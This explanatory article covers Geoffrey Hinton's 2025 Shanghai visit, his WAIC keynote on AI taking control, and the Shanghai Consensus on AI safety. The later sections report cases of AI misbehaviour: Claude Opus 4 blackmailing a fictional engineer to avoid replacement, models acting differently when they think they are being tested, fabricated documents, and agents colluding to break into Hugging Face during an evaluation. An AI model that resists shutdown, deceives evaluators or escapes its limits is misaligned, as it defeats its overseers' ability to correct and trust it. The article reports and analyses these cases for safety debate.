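# Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 Shanghai Visit, World AI Conference Speech and the Shanghai Consensus on AI Safety

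## Hinton's week in Shanghai in July 2025

In July 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton travelled to Shanghai for a week of meetings on the dangers of artificial intelligence. He joined a closed gathering of Chinese and Western scientists, signed its statement on AI safety (the Shanghai Consensus), met two senior Chinese officials and gave a keynote at the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's largest annual AI event. Hinton is one of the best-known people warning about AI, and China is one of the two countries that lead in building it.

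Hinton, then 77 and a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, made his name in the 1980s with work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called weights, while older programs followed rules written by people. For this work he shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in May 2023 after a decade there, telling reporters he wanted to speak more freely about the harms AI might do. That month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* lists Hinton among the few experts who saw it first. By December 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within three decades at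 10 to 20 percent, according to Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. This estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a calculation. He also wanted at least a third of computing resources to go to keeping AI systems in line with human intentions.

The technical name for that last aim is alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend and value. Alignment is hard partly because developers do not write a neural network's aims into it. They train the network, watch what it does and infer what it has learned. Hinton most fears loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. AI deception is behaviour that gives a system's developers or users false beliefs, for example about its aims or abilities. It matters so much in this debate because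 it could turn an ordinary alignment failure into a loss of control. Developers can retrain a badly aligned system if it misbehaves in testing, but if it behaves well only while being tested, they release it with the fault intact and may not discover the problem until they can no longer fix it.

### The scientists' meeting, and whether this was a first visit

Hinton landed on Tuesday 22 July. It was his first long-haul international journey in years, according to people close to his schedule cited by Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy that has the fullest itinerary of the trip. One of his main reasons for coming was the fourth meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which ran from the day he arrived until Friday 25 July. At these closed meetings, which began in 2023, Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about extreme AI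 risks.

The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, hosted the meeting with two local partners, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The computer scientists present included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads the Qi Zhi Institute, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister of China, was one of several governance experts who attended. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, took part remotely, as Gu (2025) reported in the Chinese-language *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*. The talks centred on deception and the possibility that AI systems could escape human control, and they produced the Shanghai Consensus. Journalists expected Hinton at the press event on Friday evening, but he did not come, and Yao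 and other scientists released the statement.

Several reports call this Hinton's first trip to China. Geopolitechs and the trade journalist Liang, in *Geoffrey Hinton’s first China visit*, both say so without qualification. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety* (IDAIS), seems to contradict them. It lists Hinton among the computer scientists who "worked with" governance experts at the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, and that meeting's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists him as an attendee.

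The two claims are compatible if Hinton was never physically in Beijing, which is the most likely reading. He certainly signed the Beijing statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* lists him among its 24 signatories but does not specify who attended in person. Tobin, who covered the next meeting in the series, in Venice in September 2024, for The New York Times, wrote that Hinton "participated remotely". The IDAIS website lists him as a signatory for both meetings, so being listed does not prove that he travelled. Song and Chen (2025), in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, a Chinese trade-paper report, describe the Shanghai keynote more narrowly as Hinton's first appearance in China to give a speech, which fits everything else on record. Whether he joined the Beijing discussions by video or only signed the statement remains unresolved.

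### The meeting with Chen Jining

On the morning of Thursday 24 July, while the scientists' meeting was still under way, Hinton visited Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. A party secretary outranks the mayor, and Chen also belongs to the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the party. Yao went with Hinton, as did two Americans, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former head of research and strategy.

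In the longer official readout, which Geopolitechs translated, Chen describes Shanghai as a city that balances development with safety and invites the guests to help build a global system for governing AI. All four visitors then "spoke in turn", but the readout summarizes their remarks together and attributes none to Hinton individually. They admired Shanghai's progress, said development and safety were equally critical, and looked forward to more global cooperation. The shorter English version, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), includes the guests' praise for the city but omits their point that development and safety are equally critical.

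Neither version mentions deception, loss of control or the statement that the scientists would release the next evening. These omissions are weak evidence about the conversation, since officials write such texts to show a leader receiving eminent guests and seldom to record an argument. A member of the Politburo gave Hinton a hearing, but there is no public record of what Hinton told him. The IDAIS organisers say that the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives after the technical discussions. They do not name these officials or executives, so it is unclear whether Chen was among them.

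### Two action plans and a trade fair

The White House had published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before WAIC opened. The Japan Times (2025) described the plan as a call to arms to keep the American lead, and expected the Shanghai conference to focus on how China could overtake the United States and profit from doing so.

The World AI Conference began in 2018. At its eighth edition, in 2025, more than 800 companies exhibited over 3,000 products, including 40 large language models and 60 robots, according to China Daily's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). More than 1,200 guests attended the opening on Saturday 26 July. China Daily's *Who they are* (2025) reported 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions for the whole conference.

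Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking official, opened the conference for the second year running. Nobody of that rank had attended before 2024. Li acknowledged that the risks of AI were attracting wide attention, asked for more agreement on how to balance development with safety, and insisted that humans should always control the technology. Most of the speech concerned access: AI as a public good, open-source software, help for poorer countries, and a proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. *Special Edition*, a recap by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, found little in the official summary that Li had not said in 2024. Concordia's staff heard the speech in person, however, and noted that the full version, which the government did not publish, went further into some of these subjects. Xi Jinping attended and spoke at the conference for the first time in July 2026,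 according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*.

On the day of Li's speech, the conference issued its own 13-point plan, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the full text. The tenth point covers safety. It proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, shared information about threats, emergency response, more spending on research into how AI systems reach their outputs, and ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse. Many safety researchers want these measures. But the verbs are soft ("explore", "promote", "advocate"), and the plan never mentions deception or a system that escapes its operators, although it includes "controllability" among its general aims. Another weakness, according to Concordia AI, is that the plan was issued in the conference's name and not directly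 in the central government's, and that no agency has the job of carrying it out.

Geopolitechs found that the Chinese and American plans both promote innovation, infrastructure and open development. They differ on who should write the rules. The American plan calls for the United States to lead in setting global standards, while the Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main channel and emphasises help for developing countries. Hinton had come to propose that the two rivals work together on keeping AI under human control, which has no obvious place in either plan.

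### Hinton at the conference

Hinton gave the first keynote of the main forum that Saturday morning, titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", and compared today's AI to a tiger cub kept as a pet. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, also warned that AI in charge of its own training could become impossible for humans to predict and control. Concordia AI considered Zheng's warning more telling than Hinton's because Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before and the leadership listens to him. In a conversation with Harry Shum, a former executive vice president of Microsoft, Schmidt argued that China and the United States should cooperate to keep AI under human control. Most of the Americans Concordia AI names in these sessions were academics and former executives.

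One of the conference's two plenary sessions, on "Development and Safety", was the first main WAIC session explicitly devoted to AI safety. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of leading Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes, organised it. Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. At the session, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, confirmed for the first time that the association had government support. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state think tank with a large role in testing AI and setting standards, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

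The session's most concrete result was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, which five firms joined in addition to the original 17. The revised commitments include preventing risks "in frontier fields" but do not define those risks, and the companies have described only in general terms how they carry them out. Interest in safety did not surge across the conference as a whole. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, out of more than 100 smaller forums, compared with 15 the year before. The main forum had also given safety and governance substantial attention in 2024, when one of the three flagship sessions was titled "Global AI Governance", but a flagship session with safety in its title was new in 2025.

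At ten past five, Hinton came from a closed meeting to the other plenary, on scientific frontiers, for a public conversation with Zhou Bowen. The audience gave him a standing ovation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) has a photograph of the two on stage. Zhou first asked whether today's AI models can have subjective experiences. Part of the conversation was about Hinton's idea that countries could share ways of making AI benevolent.

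Hinton answered with a puzzle. If a large number of thin aluminium rods are thrown into the air and frozen as they tumble, will more of them lie within one degree of vertical or within one degree of horizontal? About 114 times as many lie close to horizontal, though nearly everyone expects the numbers to be about equal. There is only one vertical line, but a horizontal rod can point anywhere around a full circle. If all directions are equally likely, the share of rods within an angle θ of vertical is 1 − cos θ and the share within θ of horizontal is sin θ, which for one degree gives roughly 0.00015 and 0.0175. With flat disks, more lie close to vertical. People use "vertical" and "horizontal" correctly all their lives while holding a false theory of them, and Hinton believes they are just as wrong about "subjective experience". He thinks multimodal chatbots, which handle images or sound as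 well as text, are already conscious.

Zhou remarked that this might shock many of the researchers present. The puzzle is good evidence that people can be confident in an everyday theory that is badly wrong. But a better theory of experience might still exclude chatbots, and Hinton gave the audience no positive reason to think it would include them.

### The meeting with Long Teng

During the conference, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and other ministry officials. According to Concordia AI's brief account of the meeting, Long told him that China "attaches great importance to both the development and safety of AI". Hinton replied that AI poses several safety risks and "must remain under human control", and called it a promising area for cooperation among all nations.

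The risks they discussed are again not specified. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control with the officials he met, because he dwelt on it so heavily in his public speeches. The inference is reasonable, but Concordia AI has a stake in the subject, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, had taken part in the IDAIS meeting and signed the Consensus. The one phrase of Hinton's that touches on the matter is nearly the same as a line in Li Qiang's opening speech, so a ministry could publish it without conceding anything new.

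## The conference speech and the tiger cub comparison

In the first half of his keynote, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", Hinton explained how language models work and why computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. In the second half, he argued that AI could take control from people and compared AI to a tiger cub. He closed with a call for an international network of AI safety institutes.

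The Chinese transcript of the speech is an edited translation with several mistakes. Hinton had given almost the same talk twice in June 2025, once in Bristol under the same title and once in Toronto, and accounts of those talks clear up most of the doubtful passages. In the transcript, for instance, intelligence depends on the "speed" of the connections in a network, and copies of a model share knowledge by averaging "bits". The abstract in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* has Hinton's usual terms, "connection strengths" and "weights", which are two names for the same numbers.

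### The 1985 model and the Lego bricks

Hinton began with an old disagreement about the essence of intelligence. For most of the last century, AI researchers thought it was reasoning, so they wrote programs that turned sentences into symbols and applied rules to them. A smaller group, which Hinton said included Alan Turing and John von Neumann, thought it was learning in a network like the brain.

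There were also two theories of what a word means. One held that the meaning is a set of features, so "cat" and "dog" are close because both are furry, alive and kept at home. The other held that the meaning lies in how the word relates to other words in sentences. In 1985 Hinton built a tiny language model that combined the two. It converted each word into a set of features, let the features of the preceding words interact, and predicted the features of the next word. It used its prediction errors to adjust both the features and how they interacted. The model stored no sentences, but it could correctly complete ones that were not in its training data. Because it was small, Hinton could see which features it had learned.

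Hinton called today's large language models its descendants. About ten years later, researchers scaled the same approach up to model real language. After another decade or so, computational linguists accepted features as a way to represent meaning. Google then invented the transformer, the network design behind current chatbots, and OpenAI showed the public what it could do. Today's models take in more words, have more layers and allow more complicated interactions, but Hinton thought the principle was the same.

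Hinton explained how we understand sentences by comparing words to Lego bricks. With enough bricks, you can build a rough model of any three-dimensional shape, and with words you can model almost anything. Unlike the bricks, words have thousands of dimensions and can change shape. Each word also has many "hands", and two words fit together only if their hands can shake. For example, "bank" has a different shape in "the bank raised its rates" than in "we sat on the bank", because the words around it have different hands. Understanding a sentence means finding shapes that let all its words fit together, much as a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. Hinton believes that people and language models both do this, and that people also "hallucinate", or make things up, for much the same reason.

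The 1985 model is a good answer to critics who call chatbots glorified autocomplete. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton explained that older autocomplete programs kept a table of common phrases, so that "fish and" led to "chips". A network that completes unfamiliar sentences must be doing something other than looking up phrases, but this does not establish that brains work the same way. The Bristol abstract contains the more careful claim that language models are the best available model of how people understand language, and Hinton told Zhao that the process is "obviously not done in exactly the same way". He also conceded that text alone is an inefficient way to learn about space and objects. His warning about AI does not depend on settling this, because a system that predicts and plans well enough could be dangerous whether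 or not philosophers agree that it understands.

### Why digital knowledge can be copied

A digital computer runs its transistors at high power so that each one is reliably on or off. This uses a lot of energy, but it lets any suitable machine run the same model and get the same result. If someone destroyed every computer running a model but kept a file of its weights, another computer could run it again, so Hinton calls such a model immortal. A brain is analog and slightly irregular, and its connection strengths suit only its own neurons. Nobody could use a copy of them, so most of what a person knows dies with that person. In return, the brain needs only about 30 watts.

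In the transcript, low power appears as an advantage of software that can run on any hardware, which is backwards. In the abstract of an earlier talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) explained that digital computers need high energy and precise manufacture so that the same model can run on different machines, and that low-power analog computing gives up this ability. An audience member at the Toronto talk, justunsix (2025), noted the same trade-off in *Frontiers of AI*, along with Hinton's conclusion that digital computing is preferable wherever there is enough energy.

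Since people cannot copy connections, they have to teach. The teacher talks, and the student's brain slowly adjusts until the student can say similar things. In the equivalent for neural networks, called distillation, developers train a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher" network. Hinton gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and called the method inefficient. A typical sentence contains about 100 bits of information, so even a listener who understood everything would receive only about 100 bits a second.

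Identical copies of a digital model can share knowledge much faster. Developers give each copy a different part of the data, and each copy calculates how its weights should change to reduce its errors. These changes are called gradients. The copies then average their gradients, or the weights themselves, so every copy gains something from what the others learned. This works only if the networks are exactly alike, because a given weight has to do the same job in each.

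Suppose a model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each. One full exchange then contains 16 trillion bits. At Hinton's figure of 100 bits a sentence, that equals 160 billion sentences, which would take someone speaking one sentence a second about 5,000 years to say.

The illustration exaggerates the difference in learning because it counts raw bits. Much of what the copies exchange is already common to all of them, while a short sentence such as "the bridge is out" can change what a listener does next. In the Bristol abstract, Hinton himself says digital models are "millions of times" more efficient at sharing. Only copies of the same model have this advantage. Two companies with different networks cannot average their weights and must use distillation or something like it.

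### The argument about control

Almost every expert, Hinton told the audience, expects people to create AI more intelligent than themselves. People have no experience of this, and he suggested that they think of chickens on a farm, which cannot understand the humans who keep them. The rest of his argument has four premises:

1. **Agents form subgoals.** An agent is an AI system that acts in the world, for example by buying things online. To do anything complicated it has to break the task into steps. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the record of an interview two weeks before the Shanghai trip, Hinton gave the example of a traveller from Switzerland to North America, who must first get to an airport.
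2. **Survival and control serve most goals.** An agent cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, and it can usually do the task better with more power. Nobody needs to give it these aims, because it can work them out.
3. **A smarter agent can talk its operators out of switching it off.** Hinton said people would be like three-year-olds trying to supervise an adult, and "manipulating a three-year-old is very easy", as Jin and Qian quoted him.
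4. **AI is too useful for every country to give up.** It helps with medicine, education, climate change and new materials. If one country abandoned it, others would carry on.

Hinton concluded that people cannot count on restraining or getting rid of a superintelligent system, and so have to train it not to want to harm them.

Hinton compared AI to a pet tiger cub. The cub is charming, but its owner has to be sure it will not kill anyone when it grows up. The owner can train it never to attack or get rid of it. For AI, Hinton said, "we have no way to eliminate it", so training is the only option.

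Hinton had been using the tiger cub comparison for months. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called it the best way to understand the situation emotionally in an April 2025 television interview. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, which he called a "wild guess". On 9 July he more or less agreed to 20 percent within 20 years, adding that all such numbers are "gut feelings". In December 2024 he had given 10 to 20 percent for human extinction within three decades. The number hardly changes even when the event and the period do, so it is best read as a way of saying that the risk is substantial.

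### Is AI like a tiger?

A tiger kills because its ancestors lived by killing, but a chatbot has no such history to make it aggressive, and its developers choose the data and rewards that shape it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, finds this reassuring. The interviewer on 9 July summarised his view as being that developers would have to design bad intentions into a model, and that current models can't plan well enough and don't know enough about the world to do much damage. Hinton replied that models were improving on all those points. They have continued to improve, so LeCun's argument about their limited abilities is weaker in late 2026 than it was then.

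The danger Hinton describes comes from competent planning, so his argument does not require AI to have a tiger's nature. A planner with no aggression could still find people in its way. In the same interview, he started to speak of a "self-preservation instinct" and corrected himself: "It's not an instinct. It would be figured out by them." The tiger comparison is useful for showing that something can be safe while small and dangerous later, but it is a poor guide to why AI would be dangerous. The comparison with three-year-olds is closer to the real argument because an AI could persuade people to release it, which a tiger could not do.

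Hinton sometimes states the premise about survival too strongly. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but that does not mean an agent will pursue survival above all else. Developers might give it limited tasks, or train it to treat a shutdown order as part of the job. When Hinton explained why agents would seek power, he included the qualification "other things being equal", and developers can try to give agents reasons not to seek it. It is unknown whether such training would still work in a system much smarter than its developers.

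Hinton often cites a case in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. On 9 July he said that the model had learned this by absorbing text from the internet. If so, it may have been at least partly copying behaviour from human stories rather than working out that it needed to survive. This matters because developers could reduce copying with better training data. Hinton told Zhao that he favours this, saying that no one would teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers. However, he does not expect better data to solve the whole problem.

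Eric Schmidt, who went with Hinton to see Chen Jining, had once suggested that people could always keep an off switch. In the December interview with Zhao, Hinton answered that a smarter AI would explain to the person in charge why using it would be a disaster, for instance because the electricity would fail and people would starve. Even an AI with no connection to the outside world could do this if it could talk. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on one person's judgement. An automatic shutdown, or one that needs several people who never speak to the system, would be harder for the AI to prevent by argument. But people build these systems to use their advice, and the more a country depends on an AI, the more often the AI will be right that turning it off would do harm.

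Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gave a very different speech in Shanghai that September. He had also been a guest at the conference session where Hinton spoke with Zhou Bowen. Sutton said that fear of AI is exaggerated and "stoked by certain organizations and people that ...", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He argued that language models are running out of useful human data and do not keep learning as people do. He wants people and AI systems to flourish through "decentralized cooperation", without needing a single common purpose.

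Sutton accepts more of Hinton's forecast than the headline implies. He expects AI to surpass human intelligence and power to go to whoever is most intelligent. He also regards AI as the next step in the evolution of the universe, and thinks people should embrace it with "courage, pride and a sense of adventure". He and Hinton agree that humans may lose their dominance, but disagree on whether that would be a catastrophe. Sutton's remark about who profits from fear doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. His claim that the world has no consensus on AI is a better objection, because Hinton's hopes for cooperation depend on governments agreeing on at least one issue.

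### Not building it

Hinton's choice, "train it or get rid of it", omits the option of not raising a tiger at all. In his comparison the cub is already in the house, but AI that outperforms everyone did not exist when he spoke. The benefits he listed are reasons to keep AI in general, but not obviously to build superintelligence, since hospitals and schools could gain a great deal from systems that remain less capable than people in most respects.

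Hinton seems to agree. He was one of the first to sign the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, released the statement on 22 October 2025, three months after the Shanghai speech. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably. Andrew Yao also signed, according to the institute's newsletter. By July 2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures.

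Signing the statement does not quite contradict the speech, because Hinton could think a prohibition would be right and still doubt that every country would obey it. Stuart Russell, another signatory, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only demands adequate safety first. Still, the statement does not explain how anyone would enforce the prohibition or recognise when an ordinary system becomes superintelligent. These difficulties make Hinton's fourth premise plausible.

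In an October 2026 interview, Hinton said that AI would not stop and that people should not refuse to use it, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. But he wanted developers to prove that a frontier system is safe before releasing it, as drug companies must, and thought there might be only a year or two left to prepare. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global AI containment body.

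### Maternal instincts

In Shanghai, Hinton admitted that nobody knows how to train a superintelligent AI to be good, and he said little about what "good" would mean. He offered an answer on 12 August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, where he said developers should give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

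He explained the idea more fully to Zhao in December. Evolution, he said, did a lot to make mothers respond to babies. A mother cannot bear the sound of crying, her hormones reward her for kindness, and she cares about the baby. He argued that people should aim to build AI that cares about them more than about itself. Such an AI might be able to rewrite its own code, but it would not want to remove the caring, just as most mothers would refuse to switch off their instincts because the baby would suffer. If one AI mother went rogue, the others would have to restrain it, since people could not.

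The mother and baby comparison improves on the tiger comparison in one respect, because an AI that cared about people would have its own reason to protect them, whereas training an animal not to attack leaves its other aims unchanged. But babies influence their mothers without controlling them, and mothers often overrule them. Hinton accepts that people would therefore no longer be in charge, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Chinese officials in July, that AI "must remain under human control".

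If a caring AI would keep caring because systems protect the aims they already have, then an AI whose care is slightly wrong, or extends to only some people, would protect that too. Developers would have to get its care right before it could resist correction. Hinton complains that nobody can align AI with human values because people's values conflict, and compares the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. An AI that cared for everyone as a mother does would face the same conflicts.

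There is also no method for building these instincts into a network. Hinton said in December that he had held the view for only a few months, and that others had thought of it before. In his conversation with Zhou Bowen, he had already worried that techniques for making AI kind might fail as it became more intelligent, just as Newton's laws fail near the speed of light. He called this a possibility worth serious research, and maternal instincts can fairly be described the same way.

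### The claim that chatbots are conscious

Hinton's claim to Zhou that chatbots are already conscious rests on his view of experience, which came up only briefly on stage. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai* (zhangxinyue, 2025) quotes him describing experience as "a relationship between you and an object" rather than a thing like a photograph.

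He gives the full argument elsewhere. He told Zhao that most people imagine an inner theatre that only they can see. If a drunk man reports a subjective experience of little pink elephants, they assume the elephants exist in his inner theatre and wonder what the elephants are made of. Hinton thinks the man is only saying that his senses are misleading him, and describing what the world would have to contain for them to be right. In his chatbot example, someone secretly puts a prism in front of the chatbot's camera. When asked to point at an object straight ahead, the chatbot points to one side. When it learns about the prism, it says it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton argues that the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do, and so would have had the experience.

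The prism story is a thought experiment, although the University of Bristol Business School's *Reflections on Geoffrey Hinton’s lecture on AI* (2025) recounts it as something a machine said. Even if a chatbot did say it, that would be weak evidence of subjective experience, because chatbots learn to talk from people. Hinton himself uses this to explain why they usually deny being conscious, saying that they repeat what people believe about AI. The same explanation would cover a chatbot that talks about its subjective experience.

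Nick Frosst, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, debated him after the Toronto lecture. *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) quotes Frosst calling language models "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree". Frosst agreed that safety matters but disagreed with Hinton about how large the risks are and what form they take.

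None of the premises about control requires AI to be conscious, and Hinton told Zhao that it is best to keep consciousness separate from the subject of AI agents. *Hinton吹哨了* (听雨, 2026) reports that he was still saying AI is conscious in June 2026, but that he said he seldom talks about it because it makes people resist his warnings about safety.

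## The scientists' meeting and the Shanghai Consensus

Earlier in the week of his conference speech, Hinton attended a closed meeting about AI systems that deceive the people who build them. This was a more immediate problem than the subject of his speech, which was mostly about machines that do not exist yet. The meeting produced the Shanghai Consensus, the fourth statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

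### From Oxford to Shanghai

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, organised it with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Tsinghua AIR, the university institute that Zhang founded, noted that only some of them signed the dialogue's statement. The Safe AI Forum, which hosted the Shanghai meeting, started as a FAR.AI project.

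The Oxford signatories asked governments to register advanced models, require independent audits and set red lines, which are specific things that AI systems must never do or be allowed to do. A developer whose system crossed one would have to shut it down. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* quotes their warning, which still described the danger as a future one, that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether".

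In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. According to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024), a system crosses the fifth line, deception, if it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is able or likely to cross the other four.

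The Venice statement of September 2024 was mainly about institutions. Its signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and wanted countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. They also wanted developers to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those in the Beijing statement. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, countries could penalize noncompliance with global standards by denying access to their markets.

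The scientists switched to the present tense in Shanghai, writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI found much of the rest familiar from earlier statements but thought this sentence suggested greater urgency. The sentence also suggests that AI systems are much closer to crossing the fifth Beijing line. Whether any had crossed it by July 2025 depends on the meaning of "consistently", which the Beijing scientists did not quantify.

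### The evidence for "already"

The organisers' account, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, mentions "several examples and case studies" of AI systems undermining control but does not identify them. The best-known examples of such behaviour at the time came from tests of models made by Anthropic, an American AI company, and its competitors.

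In one test, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. According to the system card, a safety report Anthropic published in May 2025, it did so 84 percent of the time even when the emails described the replacement as a more capable model with the same values. But the testers had left it only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. When it had more options, it tended to prefer milder ones, such as pleading with managers.

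A month later, in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic reported similar tests of 16 models from several companies. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both chose blackmail 96 percent of the time. The companies and people were again fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in less than 7 percent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. The difference suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, although a model's written comments do not reliably show why it acts as it does.

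Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4, not the one Anthropic released. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* quotes Apollo's finding that the model fabricated legal documents and took other steps to undermine its developer's intentions. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* says this version schemed more than any model tested before it, though MIRI is an advocacy group with a strong view on the dangers of AI.

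All three results are better evidence of "capability" than of "propensity". A high rate of blackmail in a story written to invite it is weak evidence of how often a model would misbehave in an office. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the meeting's hosts, published less alarming findings the same week. It had tested 18 leading models against red lines and lower early-warning lines, under a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. No model crossed a red line. On deception, most models also stayed below the early-warning line, except for some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These findings are compatible with the Consensus, which refers only to "some" systems, but someone who read only the Consensus would probably imagine something worse.

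By 2026, good test results had become harder to trust. The second International AI Safety Report, published that February, warned that models can recognise tests and hide what they can do and are inclined to do, according to Chicago Policy Review's *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (2026). The same week, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which was good at telling tests from real use. One outside evaluator thought its own tests could reveal little about whether the model was aligned.

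An incident in July 2026 is better evidence than any of the blackmail tests, because the target was a real company. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been in contact with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. That is very different from wanting to survive or rule, but the agents did escape the limits their developer had set.

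In October, Google reported a more reassuring result in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. So the behaviour is not universal, even among the most advanced models. How reassuring this is depends on whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

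### What the scientists asked for

The organisers and Concordia AI quote the Consensus only in part, but they agree on its three demands.

1. **Safety assurance from developers.** Before releasing an advanced model, a company would have to test it for dangerous abilities and behaviour. It would also have to let experts try to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. Monitoring would begin before release and continue afterwards. NetEase's *WAIC 2025*, a post by a Chinese trade publication and a weaker source, adds assessments by third parties, compulsory disclosure of risks, and a way to switch the model off at any time.
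2. **Global verifiable red lines.** Countries would agree on things AI must never do, and an international body would coordinate standards and verification. "Verifiable" means that outsiders could check compliance and would not have to take a company's or a government's word for it.
3. **Research on safe-by-design systems.** A system is safe by design if its safety follows from its construction and is not added afterwards. The scientists wanted more investment in finding out how to build one.

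Companies could start on the first demand immediately, since many already test their models, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. Monitoring after release helps, but by then the model is already in use, and a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Hinton's own objection that an AI could persuade people not to turn it off applies to the off switch.

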